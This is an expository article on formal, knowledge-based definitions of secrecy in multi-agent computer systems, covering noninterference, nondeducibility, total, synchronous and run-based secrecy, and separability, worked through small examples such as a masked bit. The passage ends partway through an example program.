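# Epistemic definitions of secrecy in multi-agent systems

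## What does it mean for one agent to know something about another?

An epistemic definition of secrecy is a mathematical condition on what one agent can find out about another. Such definitions are studied in computer security and the logic of knowledge, where an "agent" may be a person, a program, a processor or a group of users. The secret-holder, H (usually called "high" in security papers), is the agent whose state, inputs, actions or identity need protection. The observer, L (called "low", "the intruder" or "the attacker"), is the agent who must not find them out. H's secret is safe when nothing L sees lets L learn it or, in stricter versions, makes L more confident of it.

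People need an exact condition for secrecy to prove that real systems keep secrets. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) surveys computer-checked proofs of this sort, including proofs about the seL4 operating-system kernel and a model of KVM, software that runs several virtual computers on one machine. Few such conditions existed in the early 1980s. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, complained that most of the models then in print were not rigorous enough to determine whether a system was secure or to find its flaws.

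Two ideas of what secrecy should require date from the 1980s. Nondeducibility, which Sutherland formalized in 1986, requires that agent L be unable to deduce anything about agent H from what L sees. Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference, which requires that H's actions have no effect on what L sees.

Their model of a computer is a state machine. Users issue commands, each command may move the machine to a new state, and each user sees an output that depends on the state. Take any history w, meaning any sequence of commands together with the user who issued each one, and strike out every command that came from a group of users G. Then G does not interfere with a second group G′ when, for every history w and every user u in G′,

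output to u after w = output to u after w without G's commands.

If a group of users G does not interfere with another group G′, members of G′ see exactly what they would have seen if G had never used the machine. Goguen and Meseguer also apply this condition to a set of commands, regardless of who issues them. Suppose the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F do not interfere with a user u. If F did not exist at the start, u will always get the answer that there is no such file, even after other users have created F and written to it.

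Recent papers tend to use inputs in place of the 1982 paper's commands. In the version in *Violet* (Ascari, D'Osualdo and colleagues, 2026), two runs of a program that differ only in the high inputs must produce the same low outputs. Neither version mentions knowledge. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly exclude inference, so their theory doesn't cover a user who combines pieces of information he is allowed to have and deduces one he is not. To reason about that user, we need an account of what it means to know something from what one has seen.

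### Runs, points and information sets

The standard account is called runs and systems. Halpern and Moses (1990) developed it for networks of computers that exchange messages, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Halpern and O'Neill based their definitions of secrecy on the same account in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, whose first version dates from 2002.

At any moment, each agent has a local state, which is everything the agent has access to, such as its keys, the messages it has sent and received, and perhaps a clock reading. The global state is the list of all the local states plus the state of the environment, which covers everything relevant that is not in any agent's local state. In draw poker, an example from *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, a player's local state at the start is their hand, and the undealt cards can be part of the environment.

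A run is one complete possible history, represented by a function r that assigns a global state r(m) to each time m = 0, 1, 2, and so on. We write r_L(m) for L's local state in run r at time m. A point is a pair (r, m), representing run r at time m. A system is a set of runs that covers every possible history. In poker, the system contains a run for every deal and every course of play that the rules allow after it.

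Halpern and Moses stress how much we can capture by identifying a system with a set of runs. For example, two clocks agree to within a second if and only if they differ by at most a second at every point of every run. An analyst derives the runs from a protocol or a program, and in doing so has to decide what goes into each local state.

Now stand at a point (r, m) and ask what L can tell about where it is. L has only its local state to go on, so it cannot tell (r, m) from any other point at which that state is the same. These points make up L's information set:

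I_L(r, m) = all points (s, n) of the system with s_L(n) = r_L(m).

Knowledge follows at once. For a fact φ,

- L knows φ at (r, m), written K_L φ, when φ is true at every point of I_L(r, m);
- L thinks φ possible at (r, m), written P_L φ, when φ is true at one or more points of I_L(r, m).

So thinking φ possible is the same as not knowing that φ is false. Halpern and Moses relate the definition to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's possible-worlds analysis of knowledge, with points as the worlds. According to *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, a local state is essentially what game theorists call a player's type. *Non-Leaking Concurrent Objects* (2026) uses the same knowledge operator to define when a data structure that several processes share leaks information.

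Some properties of knowledge follow directly from the definition. L can know only truths, because the actual point (r, m) always belongs to L's information set. L also knows what it knows, because it has the same local state at every point in that set, and therefore the same information set and the same knowledge. For the same reason, if L does not know φ, it knows that it does not. Logicians call the resulting system S5, and Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi list its axioms in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*.

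### Time and memory

Nothing so far requires an agent to know the time or to remember anything. Security papers usually assume that agents do at least one of these, and several theorems about secrecy depend on those assumptions.

A system is synchronous when every agent always knows the time, meaning that if an agent has the same local state at (r, m) and at (s, n), then m = n. Systems usually achieve this by including the reading of a global clock in every local state.

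- *Synchronous:* L's state at time 3 contains the reading "3", so every point in its information set is a point at time 3.
- *Not synchronous:* L wakes once in run r1 and twice in run r2, in the same state each time. Its information set on waking is {(r1, 1), (r2, 1), (r2, 2)}, and L cannot tell whether the time is 1 or 2.

The second case comes from *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*. Two of the three points the agent cannot tell apart lie on the same run, which cannot happen in a synchronous system.

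An agent has perfect recall when its local state encodes all its earlier local states. Halpern and colleagues define an agent's local-state sequence at a given point as the list of local states it has gone through up to that point, with immediate repetitions removed. Perfect recall requires that whenever the agent has the same local state at two points, it has the same local-state sequence at both. An agent that passes through a, a, b, a, a does not have perfect recall. It is in state a at both the start and the end, but its local-state sequence is a at the start and a, b, a at the end. The agent cannot distinguish these two points because its local state is the same at both.

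Here are two runs from an example that Halpern and O'Neill use, with only the observer's states shown:

- run 1: X, Y1, Y2, …
- run 2: Z, Y1, Y2, …

At time 0 the observer is in state X or Z, so it knows which run it is in. At time 1 it is in Y1 either way, so it no longer knows. If we replace Y1 with the pairs (X, Y1) and (Z, Y1), and treat the later states likewise, the observer has perfect recall. It still loses some knowledge as time passes, but this loss is harmless. Halpern and Moses point out that at four o'clock nobody knows that the clock reads three, though an agent that keeps its complete history knows at four that it once knew the clock read three.

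Forgetting matters to secrecy because a check of what an observer knows now can miss a leak that it has forgotten. In the two runs above, the observer knew at time 0 everything the secret-holder would do, but a check at time 1 misses the leak because the observer has forgotten it by then. Halpern and O'Neill conclude that one should prove secrecy assuming perfect recall, rather than trust agents to forget important facts at the right time. That seems right, since an attacker can always record what it learns.

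### The masked bit

The smallest interesting system has a secret bit h, a random bit k, and an output l equal to h XOR k, which is 0 when the two bits agree and 1 when they differ. H holds h, the environment holds k, and L sees l. The bits h and k take their values at time 0, l appears at time 1, and every local state includes a clock reading. The system therefore has four runs.

| Run | h | k | l |
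|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| r3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| r4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At time 0 L has seen nothing, and its information set contains all four runs. Suppose that at time 1 it sees l = 0. The points with that local state are (r1, 1) and (r4, 1), so

I_L = {(r1, 1), (r4, 1)}.

The value of h is 0 at the first of these points and 1 at the second. Neither "h = 0" nor "h = 1" is true throughout the information set, so L knows neither and considers both possible, as it did before it looked. If L sees l = 1, the information set is {(r2, 1), (r3, 1)} and the result is the same.

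L has still learned something. The two bits agree at both r1 and r4, so when L sees l = 0, it knows that h = k. This reveals nothing about h to someone who has no access to k.

If L also sees k, its local state at time 1 holds both l and k, and no two rows of the table agree on both. When l = 0 and k = 0, L's information set shrinks to {(r1, 1)}, and L knows that h = 0. When l = 0 and k = 1, only (r4, 1) remains, and L knows that h = 1. The mask k alone is no more informative than l alone, since an observer who sees only k = 0 is left with r1 and r3, where h differs. Two agents who each hold one piece and pool them know as much about h as one agent who holds both. Halpern and Moses define a group's distributed knowledge by intersecting its members' information sets, and when l = 0 and k = 0, the sets {r1, r4} and {r1, r3} have only r1 in common.

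Ascari and colleagues write the masked bit as a two-line program and prove it secure. In it, h is any whole number, k is the mask, and l is the remainder when h + k is divided by 2. They compare this program with two variants that differ only in how the mask gets its value. If the program copies h into k, the sum is always even and l is always 0, so an observer of l learns nothing about h. If the program sets k to 0, l is the last bit of h, so the observer learns that bit.

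The word "noninterference" also fits this case somewhat awkwardly. If k is treated as one more input with a definite value, then r1 and r3 differ only in h but give different outputs, so H interferes with L by the two-run condition. If k is treated as an unknown that may take either value, every value of h is compatible with every value of l, and on this reading Ascari and colleagues call the program secure. In a single run, therefore, h makes a difference to l, but an observer who sees only l cannot tell what h is.

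### What this notion of knowledge assumes

The definition assumes, among other things, that L knows the whole system. L's information set includes only runs that can occur, so L in effect knows the program. In the masked bit example, L knows that l is h XOR k and not some other function. Halpern and Moses note the extreme consequence that even agents that see nothing, and are in the same state at every point, know every fact that holds throughout the system.

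L also knows every logical consequence of what it sees. If it knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, then it knows ψ, however long the derivation. Halpern and Moses acknowledge that, under their definition, a processor can know something without being aware of it or having computed anything to learn it. This assumption is usually called logical omniscience. It suits an attacker with unlimited computing power but is poorly suited to most cryptography, since a real eavesdropper may hold a message that would take centuries to decipher.

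Both assumptions are conservative for a definition of secrecy, because if an ideal observer does not know the secret, a slower or less well-informed observer with the same local state does not know it either. This guarantee depends on an accurate list of runs, though. Extra runs can only enlarge an information set, so any error they cause understates what the observer knows. Suppose the device that generates k has jammed at 0. The real system now has two runs, r1 and r3, and an observer who has found out about the fault can read h directly from l. An analyst who still lists four runs will prove that h is secret when it is not.

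A device that is merely biased causes a different problem. If k is 0 ninety-nine times in a hundred, and h is equally likely to be 0 or 1, an observer who sees l = 0 should bet that h = 0. But its information set is still {(r1, 1), (r4, 1)}, so it does not know that h = 0 in the sense defined here.

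## When has an observer learned nothing about an agent?

A definition of secrecy is possibilistic if it depends only on what the observer can rule out, not on probabilities. The masked bit therefore satisfies such a definition even if the mask is biased. David Sutherland's nondeducibility (1986) is the simplest possibilistic definition, and Halpern and O'Neill generalize it to agents who interact over time.

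### Nondeducibility

Sutherland starts from a set W of worlds. In his model, which Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels* summarizes, a world is one possible execution of a machine: an initial state and the sequence of changes that follow it. An information function gives each world a value. One such function, g_L, can stand for everything L sees, and another, g_H, for whatever H wants to hide. No information flows between them when, for all worlds w and w′, there is a world w″ with

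g_L(w″) = g_L(w) and g_H(w″) = g_H(w′).

Every observation L can make must therefore be possible with every value of the secret. If an observation never occurs with a particular value, L can rule out that value when it makes the observation.

Ascari and colleagues write the condition as S = π_H(S) × π_L(S), where S is the set of possible states and π_H and π_L pick out the high and low parts of each state. In a finite system, if the secret has *a* possible values and L's view has *b*, all *a* × *b* combinations must occur.

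In the masked bit, h and l each have two values, and the runs r1 to r4 include all four pairs, so the system passes. If the device that makes k jams at 0, only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) remain, and the system fails. The system also fails if L sees both k and l, because L's view then has four values and h has two, but only four of the eight combinations occur.

The Purdue slides present the same system as a stream cipher, in which one high user writes the message h and another supplies the random string k. The system satisfies nondeducibility but not noninterference. However, the two conditions are equivalent in a deterministic system with one high user and one low user.

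- Suppose noninterference holds. Take L's inputs from one world and H's from another, and run the machine on both. L sees what it would have seen if H had done nothing, which is also what it saw in the first world. So L's view is compatible with anything H might do.
- Suppose nondeducibility holds. Doing nothing is one of the things H might do, so it is compatible with every view L can have. The machine is deterministic, so for given inputs from L there is only one view that goes with H's silence. L must always have that view, whatever H does.

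Ascari and colleagues point out that the two-run form of noninterference is not useful for nondeterministic programs, since the low outputs can differ even between two runs that start from the same state. Nondeducibility still applies to such programs.

Whether the definition is satisfied depends heavily on what g_H picks out. The cipher hides the message but not the combination of message and random string, because an observer who sees l = 0 can rule out h = 0, k = 1.

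### Total secrecy and f-secrecy

Halpern and O'Neill carry the idea over to runs and systems by using points as worlds. H maintains total secrecy with respect to L when, for all points (r, m) and (r′, m′),

I_L(r, m) ∩ I_H(r′, m′) ≠ ∅.

At any point in this intersection, L has the same local state as at (r, m), and H has the same local state as at (r′, m′). L can therefore never rule out any local state that H has at some point of the system.

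Halpern and O'Neill say that total secrecy is too strong to be useful for almost any imaginable system. One problem is that it protects everything in H's state, including information that came from L, so it fails if H knows anything about L. Suppose L sends H a message that reads either "yes" or "no". Once H has received "yes", its state cannot occur together with a state in which L sent "no". Total secrecy therefore fails, even though H has revealed nothing.

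The repair is to say which part of H's state matters. Let f be a function that gives each point a value and depends only on H's local state. H maintains total f-secrecy with respect to L when, for every point (r, m) and every value v that f can take,

I_L(r, m) ∩ f⁻¹(v) ≠ ∅,

where f⁻¹(v) is the set of points at which f has the value v. This is Sutherland's condition with L's local state as g_L and f as g_H. Suppose H generates the mask itself, so that its state contains both h and k. An observer who sees l can rule out some of H's states, but if f returns h alone, L can rule out none of its values.

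Halpern and O'Neill regard f-secrecy as a technically trivial extension, because one can always define an agent whose entire local state is the value of f and ask whether that agent maintains total secrecy. Their theorems about whole states therefore also hold for parts of states, so the definitions below leave f out.

### What a clock rules out

The other problem with total secrecy is that it fails in every synchronous system, because every local state fixes the time. A state that L has at time 1 never occurs together with a state that H has at time 0, so the two information sets have no point in common. This failure can be trivial, as the masked bit shows. When L sees l = 0 at time 1, its information set is {(r1, 1), (r4, 1)}. H's information set at the start of r1 is {(r1, 0), (r2, 0)}. L has ruled out a state of H, but only because it knows that H's clock no longer reads 0.

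The same failure occurs even if L's clock is imprecise. If L knows the time only to within some tolerance, it can rule out states that H has only in the distant past or future.

Dropping the clock reading from the protected part of H's state sometimes solves the problem. It works in the masked-bit example, where h keeps its value throughout the run, but not when the secret changes predictably with time. Suppose H wants to hide how many messages it has sent, and it can send at most one per time step. At time 3, L knows that the number is not ten, even if L has seen nothing.

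Halpern and O'Neill therefore let the analyst say what L may rule out. An allowability function C gives each point (r, m) a set of points C(r, m), which must include all of I_L(r, m). L may rule out any point outside C(r, m). H maintains C-secrecy with respect to L when, for every point (r, m) and every point (r′, m′) in C(r, m),

I_L(r, m) ∩ I_H(r′, m′) ≠ ∅.

If C(r, m) always contains every point of the system, C-secrecy is total secrecy. If C(r, m) is always I_L(r, m) instead, every system satisfies C-secrecy, because L is allowed to rule out everything it does rule out. C therefore specifies the whole policy, and a careless choice can make the condition trivial.

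The main case is synchronous secrecy, in which C(r, m) contains all the points at time m, so that L may know the time and nothing more. In a synchronous system this means that, for all runs r and r′ and every time m,

I_L(r, m) ∩ I_H(r′, m) ≠ ∅.

The masked-bit example satisfies the definition. At time 1, L's information set covers the runs {r1, r4} or {r2, r3}, and H's covers {r1, r2} or {r3, r4}, so each of L's possible sets shares exactly one run with each of H's. At time 0, L's set covers all four runs, so it overlaps both of H's. For an agent that knows the time to within ε, the allowability function C(r, m) gives all points whose times differ from m by at most ε. Halpern and O'Neill believe that any definition of security for such systems will need something like an allowability function.

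C can also express a deliberate release of information. Ascari and colleagues use conditional independence for this. In one of their examples, z is an integer, and h and l are each either z or z + 1. An observer who sees l = 5 knows that h is 4, 5 or 6, so l leaks something about h. Now suppose the policy releases z, and z = 5. Then h and l can each be 5 or 6, in any combination, so once the observer knows z, l reveals nothing more about h. For an observer who sees both z and l, the matching C contains all points with the same time and the same z.

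The order of events can determine whether a program leaks. Ascari and colleagues consider a program that releases the last two bits of h and then outputs the last bit, which is harmless. If the program outputs the bit first, L learns it while it is still secret, but a check of the final states misses the leak. They therefore add a version of their condition that must hold at every stage of the run. C-secrecy needs no such addition because it already applies at every point.

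### Secrecy over whole runs

Synchronous secrecy seems to protect only H's present state. L might be unable to tell what H is doing now and still know what H did an hour ago. Run-based secrecy, the other way in which Halpern and O'Neill weaken total secrecy, covers the past and the future as well. For a set of points U, write R(U) for the set of runs that pass through at least one point in U. H maintains run-based secrecy with respect to L when, for all points (r, m) and (r′, m′),

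R(I_L(r, m)) ∩ R(I_H(r′, m′)) ≠ ∅.

For every possible state of the observer L and every possible state of the agent H, there must be a run in which both states occur, though not necessarily at the same time. L therefore cannot rule out any possible state of H, whether past, present or future.

Total secrecy implies run-based secrecy, but the converse fails, as a system with three runs shows. Each pair gives L's state and then H's, and the last pair on each line repeats forever.

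- run 1: (X, A)
- run 2: (X, B), (Y, A)
- run 3: (Y, A)

When L is in state Y, it knows that H is not in state B, because Y and B never occur together. So H does not maintain total secrecy. But L may be on run 2, where H was in state B one step earlier, so L cannot tell whether H was ever in B. Every other combination of an L state and an H state also occurs within some run, so run-based secrecy holds.

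In a synchronous system where both agents have perfect recall, synchronous and run-based secrecy are equivalent. Run-based secrecy implies synchronous secrecy even without perfect recall, because each agent's state determines the time. If a run contains a state that L has at time 5 and a state that H has at time 5, both states must occur in that run at time 5.

The other direction requires both agents to remember their past states. Assume synchronous secrecy, and take a state that L has at time 5 and a state that H has at time 3. On the run where H has that state, H is in some later state at time 5. By synchronous secrecy, some run has L in its chosen state and H in this later state, both at time 5. H remembers its past, so on that run it was in its chosen state at time 3. The run therefore contains both chosen states. When H's state comes after L's, the same argument works with L's memory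 in place of H's.

The argument fails without perfect recall. This example adds H's states to the earlier one, in which the observer is in state X or Z at time 0 and forgets which.

| Run | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L: X, H: A | L: Y1, H: B1 | L: Y2, H: B2 |
| 2 | L: Z, H: A | L: Y1, H: C1 | L: Y2, H: C2 |

At time 0, H is in state A on both runs, so L can't rule out any of H's possible states at that time. From time 1 on, L's state is the same on both runs, so it still can't rule any out. Synchronous secrecy therefore holds. Run-based secrecy fails because no run contains both Z and B1, so when L is in state Z, it knows that H will never be in B1.

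H's forgetting can also hide a leak. Suppose H writes down a number, erases it from memory, and leaves the note where L finds it. L now knows the number but nothing about H's present state, which is the same whatever the number was. Synchronous secrecy again holds, but run-based secrecy does not.

Halpern and O'Neill prove one direction of the equivalence more generally. If both agents have perfect recall and C depends only on timing, C-secrecy implies run-based secrecy. This covers agents with inaccurate clocks as well as perfect ones.

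### Separability and generalized noninterference

Much of the older literature describes a system by its traces, which are records of inputs and outputs. In the synchronous version, a trace lists L's input, H's input, L's output and H's output at every time step. Two well-known conditions on sets of traces, separability and generalized noninterference, are cases of the definitions above. John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory introduced separability, and Daryl McCullough introduced generalized noninterference as a form of noninterference for nondeterministic systems.

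- *Separability:* for any two traces, the system has a third in which L's inputs and outputs are those of the first and H's inputs and outputs are those of the second.
- *Generalized noninterference:* for any two traces, the system has a third in which L's inputs and outputs are those of the first and H's inputs are those of the second. H's outputs may be anything.

Separability and generalized noninterference are both instances of nondeducibility in which the worlds are traces. Separability is strictly stronger, as an example from *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean 1994) shows. L enters a number and gets it back, while H enters a number and gets the sum of both numbers. Suppose L enters 4 in one trace, and in another L enters 3 while H enters 2 and gets 5. Separability requires a trace in which L enters 4 and H enters 2 and gets 5, but no such trace exists. Generalized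 noninterference doesn't constrain H's output, so the trace in which H gets 6 satisfies it.

McLean considers separability close to ideal for nondeterministic systems, although it does not allow low events to affect high ones. He prefers it to the property Sutherland proposed, which requires only that any high history fit somewhere into any low history. McLean calls Sutherland's property "extremely weak".

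A system that satisfies separability also satisfies synchronous secrecy, as Halpern and O'Neill prove. One that satisfies generalized noninterference satisfies synchronous f-secrecy, where f returns H's inputs so far. The converses fail because traces are infinite. In one counterexample, H enters either 0 forever or 1 forever. L sees a finite number of 0s, possibly none, followed by 1s forever, and each such sequence can occur with either of H's inputs. The system has one more trace, in which H enters 0 forever and L sees 0 forever.

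An observer that had seen the whole infinite sequence of 0s would know that H had entered 0s, so the system does not satisfy separability. But at any point in the run, an observer has seen only finitely many 0s. A 1 may still follow, and H may or may not have entered 0s, so the system satisfies synchronous secrecy. Halpern and O'Neill think it unreasonable to assume that an agent can see an entire infinite run, which seems right.

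In limit-closed systems, separability is equivalent to synchronous secrecy, and generalized noninterference is equivalent to the f-version of synchronous secrecy. A system is limit closed if a trace belongs to it exactly when each of the trace's finite beginnings is also the beginning of some trace in the system. The example lacks the trace in which H enters 1 forever and L sees 0 forever, though it has every finite beginning of that trace. Adding the trace makes the system limit closed and separable.

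Total secrecy is possible when agents have no common clock. An asynchronous trace is a single list of events, and L sees only its own events, so its view can stay the same while H acts many times. Asynchronous separability requires that taking L's events from one trace and H's from another, and interleaving them in any way, always produces a trace of the system. This condition is strictly stronger than total secrecy.

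Halpern and O'Neill describe a system where a certain low output occurs at most once and never after a high input. Any state of L is compatible with any state of H, so total secrecy holds. Yet before the output occurs, L knows that if H has already made a high input, the output will never occur. They call this a potential weakness of their approach, which protects only facts determined by H's local state, though they could not construct a case where such knowledge does harm. Someone who wants to hide whether they acted before or after a public event might well object to L having this knowledge. An analyst can cover that case by including the order of events in H's local state, and total secrecy then correctly fails.

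### More than two agents

All these definitions involve one secret-holder and one observer. With more agents, checking them two at a time isn't enough. Suppose that k in the masked bit is the secret of a third agent. L, who sees l = 0, can't rule out any value of h or any value of k, so every pairwise check passes. But L knows that the two secrets agree. Observers can also pool what they see, so the agents who hold k and l can together work out h.

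One remedy is to group the agents into a single H and a single L, but then one must decide which groupings to check. *On Reductions from Multi-Domain Noninterference to the Two-Level Case* (Woizekowski and van der Meyden, 2016) studies this question for generalized noninterference and for a version of nondeducibility in which every sequence of H's actions must be compatible with every view L can have. Many earlier papers put all the agents who may pass information to a given agent in L, and everyone else in H. A few defined H as all the agents to whom a given agent may pass information.

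Woizekowski and van der Meyden propose checking every cut instead. A cut divides the agents into two groups, H and L, such that the policy lets no member of H pass information to any member of L. For nondeducibility, checking all cuts is stronger than either of the older methods. The older methods also have the odd defect that a system can pass under a strict policy and fail under a more permissive one. Checking cuts seems better, since agents who are not allowed to learn something individually should not be able to learn it by colluding.

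### Sharing or flow?

Most security policies allow information to pass from L to H but not from H to L. Nondeducibility, however, is symmetric, because if every value of g_L can occur with every value of g_H, the reverse is also true. In *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990), McLean concluded that nondeducibility describes information sharing rather than information flow.

He puts the argument in terms of probability. Let s be a possible value of the secret and o a possible observation. Nondeducibility requires that p(s | o) be greater than 0 whenever p(s) and p(o) are. Since p(s | o) p(o) = p(o | s) p(s), p(s | o) is then positive exactly when p(o | s) is, so a system that violates the condition in one direction also violates it in the other.

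In McLean's example, a low user must enter a number from some set. The system echoes it to a high user, who must then enter a different number from the same set. With the set {1, 2, 3}, there are six possible runs.

| L's number | H's reply | H's reply among the two left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | lower |
| 1 | 3 | higher |
| 2 | 1 | lower |
| 2 | 3 | higher |
| 3 | 1 | lower |
| 3 | 2 | higher |

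If L enters 2, it knows H's reply is not 2. Three of the nine combinations never occur, so nondeducibility fails. Yet the system is intuitively secure, since L can rule out 2 only because L itself entered it, and the only real flow of information is from L to H.

McLean noted that nondeducibility could avoid this problem if it were restricted to input-total systems, which accept any input at any time. H could then enter 2 and get an error message, and all nine combinations would occur. But he objected that a theory of information flow should not force this restriction on a model of security.

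Halpern and O'Neill grant that total secrecy is symmetric, but they answer the worry about symmetry with f-secrecy, which is not symmetric in general. The function f depends on H's local state and need not be a function of anything in L's state, so it may not even make sense to ask whether L keeps f secret from H. H can therefore know everything about L while L learns nothing about f.

Whether this helps with the echoed number depends on f. If f returns H's reply, f-secrecy fails as nondeducibility does, because L can still rule out 2. If f returns the last column of the table, which records whether H took the lower or the higher of the two numbers left, f-secrecy holds, because both values remain possible whatever L entered. H knows both numbers, so this f is a function of H's local state. Its value is arguably the right secret to protect, because it is all that H contributes to the outcome.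 But the definition of f-secrecy doesn't specify which f to use, and to choose this one the analyst must already know which part of the reply comes from L.

C-secrecy can protect the whole of H's state here. Let C(r, m) contain all the points at time m where L has made the same inputs so far, so that L may rule out whatever its own inputs and the time exclude. In this system, C(r, m) is then L's information set, and any system satisfies C-secrecy when that is so. With the same choice of C, C-secrecy would fail if the system showed H's reply to L. After entering 2 and seeing 3, L could rule out the reply 1, even though C(r, m) would still contain points where H replied 1.

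The policy has a gap, though, which appears when H chooses first and the system then prevents L from entering the same number. If the model contains only the inputs that succeed, the same six pairs occur, and an observer who has entered 2 knows, as before, only that H's number is not 2. This system also satisfies C-secrecy, although H's choice now limits what L can do. C-secrecy detects the leak if the system is input total, which means that L may try any number and the system accepts or refuses it. If the system accepts 2, L learns from that response that H did not choose 2, so C-secrecy fails.

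Woizekowski and van der Meyden assume input totality so that agents cannot learn anything from being blocked. If the model leaves out refused attempts, L knows the same about H's number under either order of play, and the two orders differ only in who moved first. McLean proposed adding time to the condition, so that information counts as flowing from H to L only if H's values come before L's.

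## Which facts about an agent must the observer never know?

Total, synchronous and run-based secrecy all require certain information sets to overlap. People who want something kept secret usually name a fact instead, such as the value of h, and want L not to know it. Halpern and O'Neill prove that the two approaches are equivalent as long as the facts are about H alone.

### Local facts

A fact φ is local to an agent when it has the same truth value at any two points where the agent has the same local state. In the masked-bit example, "h = 0" is local to H, but "h = k" is not, because H has the same local state in r1 and r2 at time 1 and h = k only in r1.

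A fact φ is local to agent j exactly when j always knows whether φ holds, meaning that K_j φ ∨ K_j ¬φ is true at every point.

- Suppose φ is local to j. At any point, j's information set contains only points where j has its present state, so φ has the same truth value at all of them. If φ is true there, j knows φ. If φ is false there, j knows ¬φ.
- Suppose j always knows whether φ holds, and take two points where j has the same state. They belong to the same information set, so φ is true at both if j knows φ and false at both if j knows ¬φ.

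Every local fact about j is therefore a claim that j is in one of a given set of its possible local states. An agent with three possible local states has eight local facts, including one that is always true and one that is always false.

### Secrecy as ignorance

The simplest case is total secrecy, which Corollary 3.13 of Halpern and O'Neill's paper covers. H maintains total secrecy with respect to L exactly when, for every fact φ local to H,

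if φ is true at some point of the system, then P_L φ is true at every point.

If an H-local fact is true at some point of the system, L must consider it possible at every point. Because the negation of an H-local fact is also H-local, this is equivalent to requiring that L never know an H-local fact unless it holds at every point of the system. Facts that hold at every point can't be kept secret from L, because L knows the system.

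Theorem 3.12 generalizes this to C-secrecy, in which L may rule out any point outside C(r, m). H maintains C-secrecy exactly when, for every point (r, m) and every H-local fact φ,

if φ is true at some point in C(r, m), then P_L φ is true at (r, m).

Under synchronous secrecy, for example, L may know an H-local fact at time m only if it holds at every point at that time.

To prove this, assume C-secrecy, and let φ be an H-local fact that is true at some point (r′, m′) in C(r, m). By C-secrecy, there is a point where L has the same state as at (r, m) and H has the same state as at (r′, m′). Since φ depends only on H's state, it is true at that point too. The point belongs to L's information set at (r, m), so L thinks φ possible there.

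For the converse, take any point (r′, m′) in C(r, m), and let φ be the fact that H is in the state it has at (r′, m′). This fact is local to H, so by assumption L thinks it possible at (r, m). L's information set therefore contains a point where H is in that state, which is the overlap that C-secrecy requires.

This second half of the proof needs a language that can name each of H's states. If the language could express nothing about H's state, every system would satisfy the condition. Halpern and O'Neill therefore require the condition to hold under every interpretation, meaning every way of assigning truth values to the basic statements.

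By the same argument, it is enough to check facts of the form "H is in state s." If H's state consists only of a number h with 256 possible values, there are 256 facts to check instead of 2²⁵⁶. A system with a clock that never stops still has infinitely many such facts, and Halpern and O'Neill concede that checking full secrecy automatically would need real advances in verification.

Run-based secrecy needs one more operator, ◇. The formula ◇φ is true at a point when φ is true at some past, present or future time in the same run. By Theorem 3.14, H maintains run-based secrecy exactly when, for every H-local fact φ that is true at some point, P_L ◇φ is true at every point.

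In the earlier example where L forgets whether it started in state X or Z, let φ be "H is in state B1". In state Z, L knows that ◇φ is false, so run-based secrecy fails.

### Lists of secrets

With this characterization, an analyst can choose which facts about H to protect by listing the H-local facts that L must never know. The analyst releases a fact by removing it from the list. If the list is short, Halpern and O'Neill expect existing tools for checking knowledge to work directly. Their standard example of unavoidable release is a password check, which must reveal to an attacker that a guess was wrong.

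Removing facts from the list of secrets one at a time needs some care, because L also knows whatever follows from the facts it learns. Suppose H holds one of ten numbered cards, and the system announces cards that H does not hold. The list contains "H holds card x" and "H does not hold card x" for each x. The first announcement violates the policy, so the analyst removes every fact of the form "H does not hold card x". The system now satisfies the policy if it announces at most eight cards, but after a ninth, L can deduce which card H holds, which is still on the list.

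An analyst can also remove too few facts from the list of secrets. If the analyst removes "H holds card 4" but keeps "H holds an even card", L is still not allowed to learn that H holds card 4, because L would then know that the card is even.

### Facts about two agents at once

The theorems guarantee secrecy only for facts that are local to H. In the masked-bit example, L is allowed to know that h = k if the environment holds the mask k. If H generates k, the fact is local to H, so L must never know it.

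A more troubling case is the asynchronous system from the previous section, in which a certain low output never follows a high input. Total secrecy holds there, yet until the output occurs, L knows that either H has made no input or the output never occurs in this run. This fact is not local to H. Suppose H has made one input. The fact is false if the output came before that input and true if the output never occurs, but H's state is the same in both cases because it records only H's own events.

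L learns something more definite when the output does occur. Suppose L has made three inputs by then. L now knows that H did nothing before L's third input, which it did not know just before the output. This fact isn't local to H either, since H's state does not record when L acted.

Knowledge of this kind can be harmful. Suppose L is a manager who has told an employee, H, to file a report before L's third message. If the output appears after that message, L knows that H missed the deadline, even though H may have filed the report since. H would surely consider that a leak.

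Besides putting the order of events into H's state, an analyst can require that the system be closed under interleavings. This means that if a trace is possible, so is every other trace with the same sequence of L's events and the same sequence of H's events. L then cannot learn how its events are ordered relative to H's. Halpern and O'Neill prove that total secrecy and asynchronous separability are equivalent in such systems. The manager's system is not closed under interleavings, because the report can follow the output but cannot precede it.

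### Secrets in programs

*Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security* (Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic, 2011) applies the same idea to programs. These programs have assignments, conditionals, loops and a command out(e), which shows the value of e to the observer. A program takes no input once it has started, so the secrets are the initial values of certain variables, and all other variables are public.

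The local state of the observer, L, is the list of outputs so far, so L remembers every output but cannot tell how many steps the program took between them. The logic combines knowledge with time. The formula Gφ means that φ is true now and at every later point of the run. The logic also has statements about the initial values of variables.

A program satisfies *absence of knowledge* when the following holds at every point of every run. Let v be the initial values of the public variables in that run. Then, for every possible choice u of initial secret values,

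P_L (the public variables started as v and the secret variables started as u).

L must therefore consider every initial secret possible together with the actual public values. Including v in the formula effectively gives L the public values, which the outputs alone might not reveal.

One of Balliu and colleagues' examples is the program

x := y; out(y)

where x and y are each true (T) or false (F). It has four runs.

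| Run | Initial x | Initial y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | T |
| 2 | F | F | F |
| 3 | T | F | F |
| 4 | F | T | T |

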